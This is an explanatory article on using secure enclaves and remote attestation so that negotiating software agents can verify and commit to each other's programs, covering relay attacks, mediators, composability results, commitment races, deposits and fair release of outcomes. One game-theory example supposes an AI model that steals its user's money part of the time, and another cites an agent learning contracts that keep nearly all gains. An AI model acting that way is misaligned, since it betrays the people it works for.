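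Sheffer and colleagues defend attestation during the handshake, using a binding that isn't among the seven. They hash the first message from each side, including gˣ and gʸ, and combine the result with the attester's public key. Since both sides contribute fresh values, every connection gives a different hash. They argue that this resists relay attacks as effectively as an exported value such as V. Sardar and colleagues disagree, because the hash contains no shared secret.

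Much seems to depend on where the TLS software runs. If it runs inside the enclave, a cheat has to pass on the enclave's own gʸ for the hash to match, and can't compute the session key without y. If it runs outside, the host knows y and can request a quote from the enclave for a handshake the host carried out itself. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge this risk and require the enclave to check the hash against the key it holds. However, some existing TEEs attest to whatever value they receive. Nathanael Ritz, another participant in the IETF's work, has been analysing this binding formally.

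The IETF set up its SEAT working group (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) in October 2025 to produce a standard. The proposal for the group called for a TLS protocol that supports mutual attestation. In March 2026, the chairs wanted the group to adopt a use-case document before it compared solutions. Six participants considered that document ready, none objected, and 13 had no opinion.

The dispute was still open in September. The latest draft of *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), which covers attestation after the handshake, dates from July, and Sheffer and colleagues' draft dates from August. Both were still proposals by individuals, and four people had their names on both. In July, Ritz and colleagues proposed a common architecture that would keep both methods.

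### A defector with a genuine quote

Suppose Column's owner runs the agreed program in a real enclave and a defecting program outside it. Row asks for a quote, and Column's host relays the enclave's quote. If the attack works, Row cooperates because it believes it is talking to the attested program. The program outside defects, so Column gets 5 and Row gets 0. The theorem about CliqueBot still holds, because Row compared the two measurements correctly, but Column's measurement came from the program in the enclave, while the program outside chose Column's move.

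Requiring Column to sign its move with the key in the quote stops this attack only while that key is secret. If the key leaks, the defecting program can sign "defect", or anything else, as though it were the enclave. A quote that covers V offers more protection, because the honest enclave won't attest to a session it didn't take part in. But no binding helps if the session's encryption keys leak along with the signing key, since the host can then take over the connection after the enclave has proved its identity.

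A relayed quote affects incentives in the same way as a forged one, so the earlier limits still apply, but the costs may differ. Unlike a stolen attestation key, a stolen TLS key may work only once. Cocos AI creates a new TLS key for every connection, so a cheat has to pay to extract one in each game. If the temptation payoff is 101, each extraction has to cost at least 98 points to remove the gain from cheating, compared with 2 points under the usual payoffs.

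## Should two agents share one enclave or run one each?

When each agent has its own enclave, much of the work is making the two enclaves recognise each other. The owners could instead share one enclave that each of them verifies once and that acts for both. This is closer to the one honest computer in Tennenholtz's theory, but it can put both sides' secrets on the same machine.

### A mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma

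Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the shared design, the enclave runs a mediator, a program that takes both agents' inputs and acts for them by a fixed rule:

```
if Row and Column have both delegated:
    cooperate for both
else:
    defect for whichever one has delegated
```

Each owner checks the mediator's quote and then decides whether to delegate. An owner who delegates gives the mediator the means to move, such as control of an account, while one who refuses plays the game directly. If Row delegates, Column gets 3 by also delegating, 1 by refusing and defecting, or 0 by refusing and cooperating.

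In the separate design, each owner runs CliqueBot in its own enclave, and the enclaves attest to each other. The payoffs are the same as with the mediator.

Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008) uses this rule to introduce mediators, which he studied with Dov Monderer. A mediator can't force agents to use it, and its only power is that they can rely on it. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) restates the formal definition. A mediator consists of the messages each agent may send it and a joint strategy for every group of agents that might send one. If everyone delegating to the mediator is an equilibrium, the result is called a mediated equilibrium.

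Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a "minimal" mediator, which accepts only the message "act for me", can implement any mediated equilibrium. They also studied strong equilibria, in which no group of agents can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. Every symmetric two-player game has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents delegate to the mediator in this equilibrium.

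### How a mediator differs from a program that reads programs

A mediator chooses the moves of everyone who delegates to it, whereas CliqueBot chooses one player's move after reading the other player's program. The mediator needs only the identities of the players who delegate, so no program has to contain another's measurement. This removes the circular dependency between the two enclaves.

The mediator also makes the decision to join easier, because delegating to it never earns less than playing directly, whatever the other owner does. CliqueBot offers no such guarantee, because an opponent's program could reward some other program. For example, against an opponent that cooperates only with DupocBot, CliqueBot gets 1, while DupocBot gets 3 if it can prove the opponent will cooperate.

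A mediator can also use a single coin flip to coordinate both moves. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give a game where this matters:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

A mediator that flips a fair coin to decide who relinquishes gives each player an average payoff of 5. If the players randomise independently, the best equal average payoff is 3.125, when each fights with probability 5/8.

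Separate programs can close this gap by creating a shared coin, which Kalai and colleagues do with a jointly controlled lottery. In a simple version, each side picks a random bit and the outcome depends on whether the bits match, so neither side can bias it alone. They prove that, with this lottery, separate commitment devices can reach every individually rational payoff that a shared coin allows in a two-player game. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorcing couple hires a lawyer, and a "flexible" lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Two enclaves work like these two lawyers, while a mediator is like one lawyer acting for both spouses.

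In some games, punishing an owner who refuses to delegate can hurt the agent that delegated. This isn't a problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the best reply anyway. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a less risky rule. If both agents delegate, the mediator replaces the outcome they would have reached with one that is better for both. In the experiments, agents delegated to this mediator much more often than to a punishing one. Mediators also seem to suit language models. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues found that mediation and contracts produced more cooperation than repeated play or reputation.

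A shared enclave can accept a program from each owner and run them against each other, as the computer does in Tennenholtz's model, so it doesn't have to impose one rule on both sides. DupocBot could then analyse the exact code that will run, without rebuilding it to check a hash. Owners upload their programs after the hardware has measured the enclave, so the quote identifies only the software that runs them. Owners have to verify that this software passes on the right program texts and carries out the moves the programs output.

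### What a secure processor can and can't replace

A mediator that handles secrets must keep them as well as follow its rule. Pass and colleagues use their model of attested execution to study when secure processors can replace a trusted third party. They model all such processors as one ideal service. A registry lists the parties that have a processor, and only those parties can run enclaves, which keep their state between inputs.

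The test they apply is universal composability. Imagine that both parties give their inputs to a perfectly honest third party, which returns the answer and reveals nothing else. A protocol passes if a cheat can achieve nothing by attacking it that would be impossible in this ideal arrangement, even when other protocols run at the same time. This suits agents that conduct many negotiations on the same hardware. The results for computing a joint answer from two private inputs are:

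| Parties with a secure processor | Added setup | Composable computation |
|---|---|---|
| Both | None | Possible |
| Only one | None | Impossible |
| Only one | Common reference string with identity keys | Possible |

One of the two causes of the second result is the manufacturer's key that all applications share. Suppose Row has a processor and Column doesn't. Row sends Column a signed output, and Column shows it to a journalist. Column couldn't have produced it, so it proves that somebody with a processor took part. An honest third party would have left no such evidence. If Column also has a processor and signatures are anonymous, Column could have made the output itself, so the journalist learns nothing from it. If signatures identified the processor, the output would be evidence again.

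The other cause is how cryptographers prove this kind of security. They construct a simulator, an algorithm that imitates the real protocol for the cheating party, here Column, while dealing only with the ideal third party. The simulator must work out Column's input to pass it to the third party. If Column has no processor, the simulator sees only the messages Column sends. If it could extract the input from those, Row could too, and the input wouldn't be secret. If Column has a processor, Column must enter its input there, where the simulator can read it.

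When both parties have processors, the protocol works like this:

1. Each party installs an agreed program in its own enclave.
2. The enclaves exchange attested Diffie–Hellman values and derive a shared key.
3. Each party gives its input to its own enclave, which encrypts it for the other enclave.
4. Each enclave decrypts the other side's input and computes the answer, and each party reads the answer from its own enclave.

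The amount of cryptography doesn't depend on the length of the computation. But the program contains a backdoor, needed for the proof, that lets a host supply a value and have its enclave sign it as the answer. This doesn't harm the other party, which reads the answer from its own enclave. Agents that accept each other's signed outputs as moves couldn't use the protocol unchanged, because a host could have its enclave sign either move.

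In the third result, parties without processors can use somebody else's. A trusted authority publishes a common reference string and can issue each party an identity key, which honest parties never request. The server then proves to Column that it has either a valid attestation or Column's identity key. Column never requested the key, so it can conclude that the attestation is valid, but an outsider can't, because Column could have obtained the key and made the proof itself. The enclave also reveals a party's channel key to anyone who presents that party's identity key, which solves the simulator's problem. Pass and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer could be the authority, but it would then hold a master key that could expose everyone's inputs.

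This applies to a shared enclave in a cloud if the agents' owners have no processors of their own. The impossibility result means that, without added setup, no protocol can match the honest third party for every kind of joint computation. It doesn't mean that the cloud provider can read the agents' inputs. Two companies that plan to announce their deal may not mind leaving evidence that they negotiated. The results also don't cover whether both sides are sure to receive the answer, which Pass and colleagues treat separately.

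### Whether real hardware meets the ideal

The model assumes that enclaves never leak or lose their state. In *AGATE* (2025), Martinico and Kohlweiss say published attacks make it unclear whether any real TEE can meet this standard. They replace the single ideal with a description of the features a program can use, the attacks open to a host, and the contents of an attestation, but they don't test particular products. Some hardware doesn't guarantee even the unique enclave identifiers in Pass and colleagues' model.

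Their framework covers the following attacks. The last column applies each one to negotiating agents.

| Attack | What the attacker can do | Possible use against an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | Stop the enclave and erase its working memory | Prevent a move |
| Rollback | Return the enclave to an earlier state | Repeat a negotiation with a different offer |
| Fork | Run several copies from one state | Make conflicting promises |
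| Transparent enclave | Learn the random numbers the program uses | Recover the agent's signing key |
| Manufacturer backdoor | Extract records from an honest host's enclave | Learn both sides' secrets |

A protocol's designer states which enclave features it needs and which attacks it can withstand, and these depend on the task. Martinico and Kohlweiss cite a protocol that is secure in the ideal model but leaks confidential data if the host can roll the enclave back. But even transparent enclaves can support some useful protocols, because the processor's attestation key stays secret. An agent in such an enclave could have the processor attest to each move, instead of signing it with a key that the host might learn.

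Martinico and Kohlweiss also show how to combine weak hardware with a protocol that makes up for a missing feature or blocks an attack. In their example, trusted storage prevents rollbacks. They describe the work as theoretical, and building such hardware would take more detailed engineering.

### Selling an invention inside one enclave

In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) apply a shared enclave to an old hold-up problem in economics. An inventor wants to sell an idea, but a buyer won't pay without seeing it, and once the buyer has seen it, they can use it without paying.

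In their model, the invention is worth ω, a number between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. The seller could earn αω without the buyer, and reveals a part worth d. If the buyer pays a price P, the payoffs are

seller: P + α(ω − d)

buyer: d − P

If the buyer takes the idea without paying, P disappears from both lines. The buyer always gains by not paying, so the seller reveals nothing. With ω = 0.8 and α = 0.2, the seller earns 0.16 on its own and the buyer earns nothing.

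The enclave lets the two sides' agents examine the invention and bargain before anything leaves:

1. Both owners choose whether to delegate. If either refuses, they return to the game without an enclave.
2. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention.
3. Inside the enclave, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent.
4. The buyer's agent offers a price within its budget and chooses "accept", or chooses "exit".
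5. The seller's agent accepts if the price matches the agreed way of splitting the value, and otherwise exits.
6. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either exits, it deletes everything.

Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents divide the gain from trade equally, which is the Nash bargaining solution here. The seller then receives a share θ = (1 + α)/2 of the invention's value. In the example, θ is 0.6 and the price is 0.48. The seller gains 0.32 compared with working alone, and the buyer also gains 0.32.

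They prove that, with a secure enclave and agents that serve their owners perfectly, the equilibrium is full disclosure at the price θω. Both sides gain whenever α is below 1. They call this equilibrium unique, but it is unique only if both owners enter the enclave. If each expects the other to refuse, neither can gain by delegating alone, so mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, as mutual defection is in the program game.

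The buyer's agent sees the whole invention, which is an advantage over cryptographic proofs of selected properties. With such a proof, a buyer who wants a forklift might verify that the product can lift 10,000 pounds but discover only after paying that it is an elephant.

### When the enclave or the agents are imperfect

To protect valuable inventions, Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among several TEE providers, so that any k of them could reconstruct it but fewer could not. Suppose k providers collude and share the proceeds equally. They escape detection with probability 1 − pₖ, and each pays a penalty C if caught. Collusion brings no gain if

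(1 − pₖ)ω/k ≤ pₖC

so the most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect is

Φ = kpₖC/(1 − pₖ)

For a rough estimate, they take five providers, any three of which could recover the secret. They set C at $7.5 billion, each provider's share of the value of future TEE business. The chance of detecting one breach is 0.5%, and they assume that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to notice. The last row below is their case, and the others apply the same formula to simpler ones:

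| Providers needed to steal the secret | Chance of detection | Largest protected value |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5% | $38 million |
| Three, with independent chances of detection | 1.5% | $341 million |
| Three, with conspiracies easier to notice | 4.4% | About $1 billion |

Two thirds of the billion-dollar figure therefore depends on conspiracies being easier to notice. The penalty also assumes that the thief is a TEE provider with a business to lose. A buyer who hosts the enclave and attacks the chip has no such business, so a neutral host is safer. Dividing the secret helps only if no single enclave reassembles it for the agents to inspect. That requires adding secure multi-party computation, a way of computing on data while it stays divided.

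If an invention is worth more than Φ, the seller reveals only a part worth Φ. Both sides still do better than with no disclosure, although they lose some of the possible gain.

The agents may also make mistakes. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the buyer's agent misses the correct price by a random amount between −E and E. The seller's agent rejects every underpayment, so half of the deals fail. A budget limits the overpayments. When θ is 0.6, the buyer's average gain falls to zero at E = 0.4 without a budget limit and at E = 0.6 with a limit of 0.6, the correct price for the most valuable invention. With errors of up to twice θ in either direction, the buyer gains on average only if θ is below 6/11. Since θ = (1 + α)/2, this requires a seller who could earn less than an eleventh of the invention's value without the buyer.

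These errors are random and average zero before any rejections. If an opponent could persuade an agent to overpay, the agent's errors would go in one direction, and the budget might be its owner's only protection.

### Comparing the two designs

| | One shared enclave | One enclave each |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the host | Both owners depend on one host | Each owner depends on the other's enclave resisting its host |
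| Vendors | One that both accept | Possibly two, and each owner relies on both |
| Privacy | Both sides' inputs are on one machine | Inputs can stay at home if the decision doesn't combine them |
| Denial of service | One host can stop both agents | Each host can stop its own agent |
| Updates | Both owners approve one new measurement | Each agent has to accept the other's new measurement |

A neutral host has less reason to cheat than either player, but it can still interfere. It could start two copies of the mediator and connect Row to one and Column to the other. Each copy would receive only one delegation and defect, leaving both players with a payoff of 1. Pass and colleagues' protocol for a single processor prevents this by having the parties compare enclave identifiers before they continue.

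The shared design stops the trick in which Row's host withholds Column's quote and collects a payoff of 5. If the host blocks one owner's message, the mediator defects on the other owner's behalf. But a host could still deliver one of the mediator's moves and suppress the other. Where possible, the mediator should put both moves in a single message, such as one transaction that makes both payments.

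Separate enclaves don't always give better privacy than a shared one. Two CliqueBots can keep their owners' data on their owners' machines because they only compare measurements. But when the result depends on both parties' secrets, Pass and colleagues' two-processor protocol sends each secret to the other party's enclave. An inventor who used it would put the invention on a machine in the buyer's building. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* instead models agents that reveal private information conditionally, and gives conditions under which they can reach efficient outcomes without a third-party mediator.

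Using two vendors can raise or lower the risk of exposure, depending on how the secret is stored. Suppose each vendor has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. If both vendors' enclaves hold the complete secret, the chance of exposure is 1.99%. If each holds half of a divided secret and a thief needs both halves, it is 0.01%. Separate enclaves still require a trusted party. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) makes the similar point that replacing a mediator with messages between the players shifts their trust to the infrastructure that certifies their keys.

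Updates are easiest when a shared enclave accepts each agent as an upload. An owner can then change its agent without changing the enclave's measurement, and the other agent can examine the new text before choosing its own move. Changing the mediator's rule still requires both owners' consent, so either owner can delay a security patch by refusing to delegate to the new version.

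## Who has to reveal and commit first?

A shared enclave can wait until both owners have uploaded their programs before it shows either program the other's text. With separate enclaves, no intermediary coordinates the exchange, so one attestation quote arrives first, and whoever receives it can study it before answering.

A player in a program game chooses a program, proves which program it is, and gives up the ability to replace it. These steps happen together in Tennenholtz's model because, as Kalai and colleagues describe it, the two players submit their programs simultaneously. With attestation, the steps can happen at different times. Column can wait for Row's quote before choosing a program, and Row's host can send a quote, shut the enclave down and start a different program.

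A quote therefore proves a choice, but making that choice final requires a mechanism outside the enclave. Row could move the money at stake into an account that only the attested enclave's key controls, or Column could record that key and refuse moves signed with any other key.

### Going first in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose Row binds itself to a program and shows it to Column, who then picks the best reply. With the usual payoffs, the results are:

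| Row's program | Column's best reply | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 0, 5 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 1, 1 |
| CliqueBot | CliqueBot | 3, 3 |

Going first with CliqueBot is safe because Column's best reply is a copy of CliqueBot, and any other program gets Column at most 1. This holds even if Column tailors its program to the code it sees. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this kind of tailoring in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, where they had a language model write and refine code against an opponent's fixed, visible code.

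*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models players who deploy smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, one after another. Going first is never a disadvantage in this model, because the first player can deploy an empty contract that commits it to nothing. The paper distinguishes a Stackelberg leader, who fixes a strategy in advance, from a reverse Stackelberg leader, whose contract depends on the follower's contract and can therefore punish the follower for a bad choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a leader who can only fix a move gets a payoff of 1, while a leader who uses CliqueBot gets 3.

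The order also affects how complicated the second program has to be. Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, discuss a firm that promises to charge a high price if its competitor does, and otherwise to sell at cost. If that promise binds first, the competitor can just set the high price. If both firms move at once, a competitor that sets a high price unconditionally can be undercut, so it needs a conditional contract too. Similarly, Column can respond to Row's conditional program with "always cooperate" if the program rewards that, but only once Row can no longer replace the program.

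If two firms each sign a contract promising to charge a high price if the other does, the contracts are consistent with both high and low prices. Peters and Szentes remove this ambiguity by making each contract depend on the other's text. Using self-reference much like Kleene's, they write a contract under which a firm cooperates only if the other firm has signed a copy of the same contract. In the version published in 2012, they prove a folk theorem for players who know each other's payoffs. When players have private information, such contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a central mechanism designer could.

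The commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues also relies on devices that respond to each other rather than to moves. For any finite two-player game, they construct one set of devices that covers all the payoffs in the theorem. Each player can also decline to commit and choose a move in the original game, and the opponent's device can't react to that move. But the players choose their devices simultaneously, and the theorem, like Tennenholtz's, doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect non-binding talk beforehand to solve this coordination problem.

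If one side can bind itself first, it can make the selection alone, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Row commits to this program:

```
if other_program == "always cooperate":
    cooperate with probability 0.4
else:
    defect
```

Column gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 by submitting "always cooperate" and at most 1 with any other program. Row then averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Going first is safe for Row but leaves Column only slightly better off than mutual defection would.

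### "80 for me or nothing"

The advantage is easier to see when two agents divide 100 units. Each program demands an amount. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both sides get what they demanded, and otherwise neither gets anything. Here are the payoffs for three possible demands:

| | Column demands 20 | Column demands 50 | Column demands 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row demands 20** | 20, 20 | 20, 50 | 20, 80 |
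| **Row demands 50** | 50, 20 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Row demands 80** | 80, 20 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When Row and Column choose at the same time, 80–20, 50–50 and 20–80 are all equilibria. If Row binds itself to 80 and Column sees this before choosing, Column's best reply is to take 20. Column would have got the 80 if it had bound itself first.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if adding commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The game of dividing 100 units is not resilient. Their *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) describes a similar problem in auctions for space on a blockchain. Under certain conditions, the first user to deploy a suitable contract gets a transaction into the next block almost free and forces the others into a lottery for the remaining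 space. All the users benefit, while the miners lose fees they would have collected.

Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which one agent learned to propose contracts that kept nearly all the gains from coordination. They expect deployed agents to compete to go first, for example by flooding the network so that a mediator never sees anyone else's commitment.

People seem to hold back somewhat when given the power to commit. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen (2025) let the responder in a bargaining experiment commit in advance to rejecting proposals. Responders used this power, but less than theory predicts, and they were less aggressive than proposers who faced the same incentives in an ordinary ultimatum game. An owner who optimises a program for profit may not build in that restraint.

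Fixing the order of commitments can also help. *Sequential commitment games* studies players who can make irreversible commitments at their decision points, taken in a prescribed order. For two players, some order always leads to an efficient outcome, where neither can do better without making the other worse off. The result doesn't hold for four players. It also doesn't guarantee fairness, since an 80–20 split is as efficient as a 50–50 split.

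### Commitment races

If the first side to commit gets more, both sides have a reason to hurry. Writers on AI call this a commitment race. Committing at an earlier time isn't always enough to win it. If Row commits at noon and Column commits at one without having heard about it, neither has influenced the other.

If both sides commit without knowing what the other will demand, their demands can clash. Suppose two owners are dividing 100 units, and each demands 80 three quarters of the time and 20 otherwise. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, but in 9/16 of games both demand 80 and get nothing. Each averages 20 units, when an even split would have given them 50. Even agents that only want a fair division can clash. If Row considers 55 its fair share and Column insists on 50, their demands add up to 105, which is more than there is to divide.

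A less brittle policy is to accept an excessive demand only some of the time. If Column considers 50 fair, it can accept a demand for 80 with probability slightly below 5/8, so that Row averages slightly less than 50. It would accept a demand for 55 about 91% of the time, so a small disagreement about fairness would seldom prevent a deal.

This works only if Row expects the policy when it chooses its demand. If Row has already bound itself to 80, Column averages less than 12.5 by following the policy but gets 20 by giving in. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that an agent avoid simulating the other side until it has committed itself. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap in demands from escalating.

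Reading the other program first can be a disadvantage. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can simulate the other at a cost and learn its move. If a subsidy makes simulation worth more than it costs, the simulator always simulates, and the other player effectively moves first. In one of the paper's games, the simulator gets a payoff of 2 in the original equilibrium. With a subsidy, the other player switches to a move that leaves the simulator with 1, before counting the subsidy.

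Simulation helps both sides when lack of trust is the only obstacle. In the paper's main example, Alice can hand $100,000 to an AI assistant, which either earns $50,000 for her and its maker to share equally or steals everything. Without simulation, she keeps her money in the bank. If she can simulate the assistant for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she does so five times in six and otherwise trusts it without simulating it, while the maker has it steal 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the maker gains $25,000.

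### Publishing a hash before the quote

An agent can avoid becoming a follower by fixing its choice before it looks at the other program, while still checking that program before it cooperates. Two agents can do this with a cryptographic commitment:

1. Each owner chooses a program, including its allowlist and any settings that affect its behaviour.
2. Each side draws a long random number and publishes a hash of its name, measurement, settings and that number.
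3. When both hashes have arrived, each side sends its quote, its settings and the random number.
4. Each side recomputes the other's hash and rejects anything that doesn't match.

If Row's hash didn't include a random number, Column could hash the measurements of all the well-known agents and see which one matches. Including Row's name in the hash prevents Column from copying the hash and later copying what Row reveals. Each side also has to accept only one hash from the other, or a host could publish several and later reveal the contents of whichever suits it.

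Kalai and colleagues suggest the same method for a contract that requires sealed envelopes. Each player submits a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can feasibly tell which until the player reveals the factors.

Publishing hashes stops Column from choosing its program after seeing Row's, but Column can still quit. Suppose Column has committed to demanding 50, and Row reveals its program first, showing a demand for 80. Column will get nothing if it continues, but it can claim that its network failed, ask to start again, and submit a program that accepts 20. If Row reveals a demand for 20 instead, Column can quit and return with a demand for 80. In both cases, Row has revealed its program without learning anything about Column's.

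Row can refuse to restart, but refusing gives up a deal that may still be worth something, so the refusal is most credible if Row's program enforces it. Two CliqueBots don't have this problem, because seeing the other's program doesn't give either owner a better choice.

### Deadlines

A common deadline determines when a party that hasn't responded is treated as having withdrawn, but on its own it encourages both sides to wait. If quotes are due at noon, each owner wants to send last, and the one with the faster connection may read the other's quote in time to change programs. Separate deadlines, first for the hashes and later for the quotes, are better because a hash reveals nothing useful.

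Even then, a missing quote doesn't show who is to blame. Column may have withheld it, or somebody may have blocked the connection. The two sides also need a record of arrival times that neither controls, since an enclave that gets the time from its host can't verify whether a message was late.

### Deposits lost on withdrawal

Deposits make quitting expensive. Suppose Column would get w by continuing and w′ by returning with a better program, and Row agrees to restart with probability π. If Column loses a deposit D by quitting, it gains nothing from doing so when

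D ≥ πw′ − w

If Row always restarts, a deposit of 30 stops Column from giving up a payoff of 50 to return for 80. A deposit of 20 is enough when Column would get nothing by staying and 20 by returning. If Row restarts only half the time, Column has no reason to give up 50 for a 50% chance of 80, even without a deposit.

This calculation assumes everyone knows what quitting could be worth. If Row's program reveals a trading method that Column can use elsewhere for 1,000 units, a deposit of 30 won't make Column stay. Sun and colleagues argue more generally that penalties fall short when payoffs are occasionally enormous. They cite incidents in which somebody exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million.

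Honest agents also lose deposits when their machines crash. If the deposit is 30 units and crashes forfeit it in 1% of games, the average loss is 0.3 units per game. A rival could cause more forfeits by blocking messages, and it has more reason to do so if it receives the forfeited deposits.

The rules for forfeiting a deposit can be open to attack. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow schemes that both hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one, a seller who commits first can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that actually arrived and lose the deposit. The other is Stackelberg resilient, meaning that it resists this kind of attack.

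### Verifying before telling the hosts

Column's owner has to learn what Row's program is to quit at the right moment. The enclaves can instead exchange details of their programs over an encrypted connection and hide those details from both hosts until the enclaves have decided. *Conditional Recall* models a similar ability as a pill that makes a player forget chosen information. The player remembers taking the pill, and the other players see the player take it. An enclave can forget in this way by deleting what it learned if there is no deal, for example when the sale of an invention falls through.

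Somebody still has to send the first quote. Row's enclave shouldn't reveal its program until it knows that an enclave with the right deletion rule is at the other end, and Column's enclave has the same problem. One solution is for both hosts to start the same public program, a shell that contains neither agent:

1. The two shells attest to each other. This reveals nothing private, because both owners already know the shell's measurement.
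2. Each host loads its agent into its own shell, which hashes the agent.
3. The shells exchange the hashes, along with the source code if the agents need it.
4. Each agent decides whether to accept the other.
5. If both accept, the shells tell their hosts and bind the agents to the deal. Otherwise they report only "no deal" and delete the rest.

Players can achieve more by revealing information only once there is a deal than by disclosing it unconditionally. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives examples in which players reach efficient outcomes only if they can make their disclosures conditional.

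A host can still learn something from "no deal". Column's host could load an agent that demands 99 units, then one that demands 98, and so on until Row's agent accepts. Column loses nothing when Row's agent refuses, and the first acceptance gives Column the most Row was willing to concede. Row's agent can limit how often it negotiates with the same owner, but Column may return under another name, so Row may also need a deposit or a fee for each attempt. The shells can't stop a host from cutting the power during the last step, when one side may already have the result.

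## Can both agents be sure of receiving the outcome?

Suppose both agents have accepted each other's programs and their enclaves have agreed on a deal. Each owner still needs to receive a result from their enclave, such as the other side's signed move, a payment, or the answer to a joint calculation. If Column's enclave releases the result one message before Row's does, Column's host can take the result and drop the message Row is waiting for.

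Cryptographers call a protocol fair if either both parties get the result or neither does.

### Why the last message is a problem

Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties who don't trust each other can't compute every function fairly just by exchanging messages. His proof concerned coin tossing. Pass and colleagues describe a simpler argument about signing contracts, in which Row and Column each want the other's signature on the same document:

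1. Suppose a fair protocol exists and takes 20 messages, the last of them from Row.
2. Row learns nothing by sending message 20, so it must already be able to produce Column's signature before sending it.
3. If Row stops at that point, fairness requires that Column can produce Row's signature too. Message 20 was therefore unnecessary, and the first 19 messages are a fair protocol on their own.
4. The same reasoning removes message 19, then message 18, and eventually all of them. Row and Column would then have each other's signatures without communicating, which is impossible unless signatures are easy to forge.

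The argument doesn't work for every function, and researchers have found some that two parties can compute fairly. But a trusted setup doesn't make fairness possible for the rest. Choudhuri, Green and colleagues (2017) note in *Fairness in an Unfair World* that Cleve's result holds even if the parties share a common reference string.

Cleve's result is about malicious parties, who may stop for any reason, whereas players in a program game stop only if they gain by it. Groce and Katz study such rational players in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*. They point out that an earlier impossibility proof for rational players used a case in which nobody had a reason to compute the function, even with fairness guaranteed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, a player can gain by stopping. If Column collects Row's signed "cooperate" and withholds its own, Column gets 5 and Row gets 0.

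### What a trusted clock changes

Enclaves alone don't solve the problem. An enclave without a clock has to ask its host for the time, so an instruction to release the result in an hour becomes an instruction to release it when the host says an hour has passed. Pass and colleagues therefore examine what changes when enclaves have trusted clocks, which their hosts can't alter:

| Who has an enclave with a trusted clock | Any joint computation | Coin toss |
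|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Impossible to do fairly | Impossible to do fairly |
| One party | Impossible to do fairly | Δ-fair |
| Both parties | Δ-fair, with Δ(r) = 2r | Δ-fair |

Δ-fairness is weaker than ordinary fairness because it allows a delay. If a cheating party gets the output by round r, the honest party must get it by round Δ(r). Δ must be a polynomial, so the wait cannot grow exponentially. With Δ(r) = 2r, an honest party never waits more than twice as long as the cheating party.

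### Halving the delay

The protocol that achieves this starts with a very long delay and shortens it a little at a time. With a starting delay of 1,024 rounds, it works like this:

1. The enclaves exchange their owners' inputs and both compute the result, as in the two-processor protocol of Pass and colleagues.
2. Neither enclave releases the result yet. Each sets its release time to round 1,024.
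3. In each turn, the enclaves send each other an acknowledgement. An enclave that receives one halves its release time.
4. After ten turns, both release times have fallen to round 1, and both owners get the result.

Now suppose Column's host accepts Row's acknowledgement in some turn but blocks the one going back. Column's enclave halves its release time once more, and Row's doesn't. Ignoring the time that the acknowledgements take, the owners get the result in these rounds:

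| Turn in which Column stops | Column gets the result | Row gets the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Round 512 | Round 1,024 |
| 4 | Round 64 | Round 128 |
| 6 | Round 16 | Round 32 |
| 10 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
| Never | Round 1 | Round 1 |

Row doesn't need Column's help after the stop, because the result is already inside Row's own enclave. Row only has to keep its machine running until the release time.

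Pass and colleagues set the starting delay to 2^λ rounds, where the security parameter λ determines how hard the cryptography is to break. A delay of 1,024 rounds corresponds to λ = 10. With λ = 128, a cheat who stopped in the first turn would have to wait 2¹²⁷ rounds, which would in effect cancel the deal for both sides.

### When only one side has a clock

If Row has an enclave with a clock and Column has only an ordinary computer, nothing can prevent Column from running its remaining steps immediately, as if the time had already passed. Suppose an honest run takes 100 rounds. Whenever Column stops, it can get any result it is able to compute by round 100, so Row must have the result by round Δ(100).

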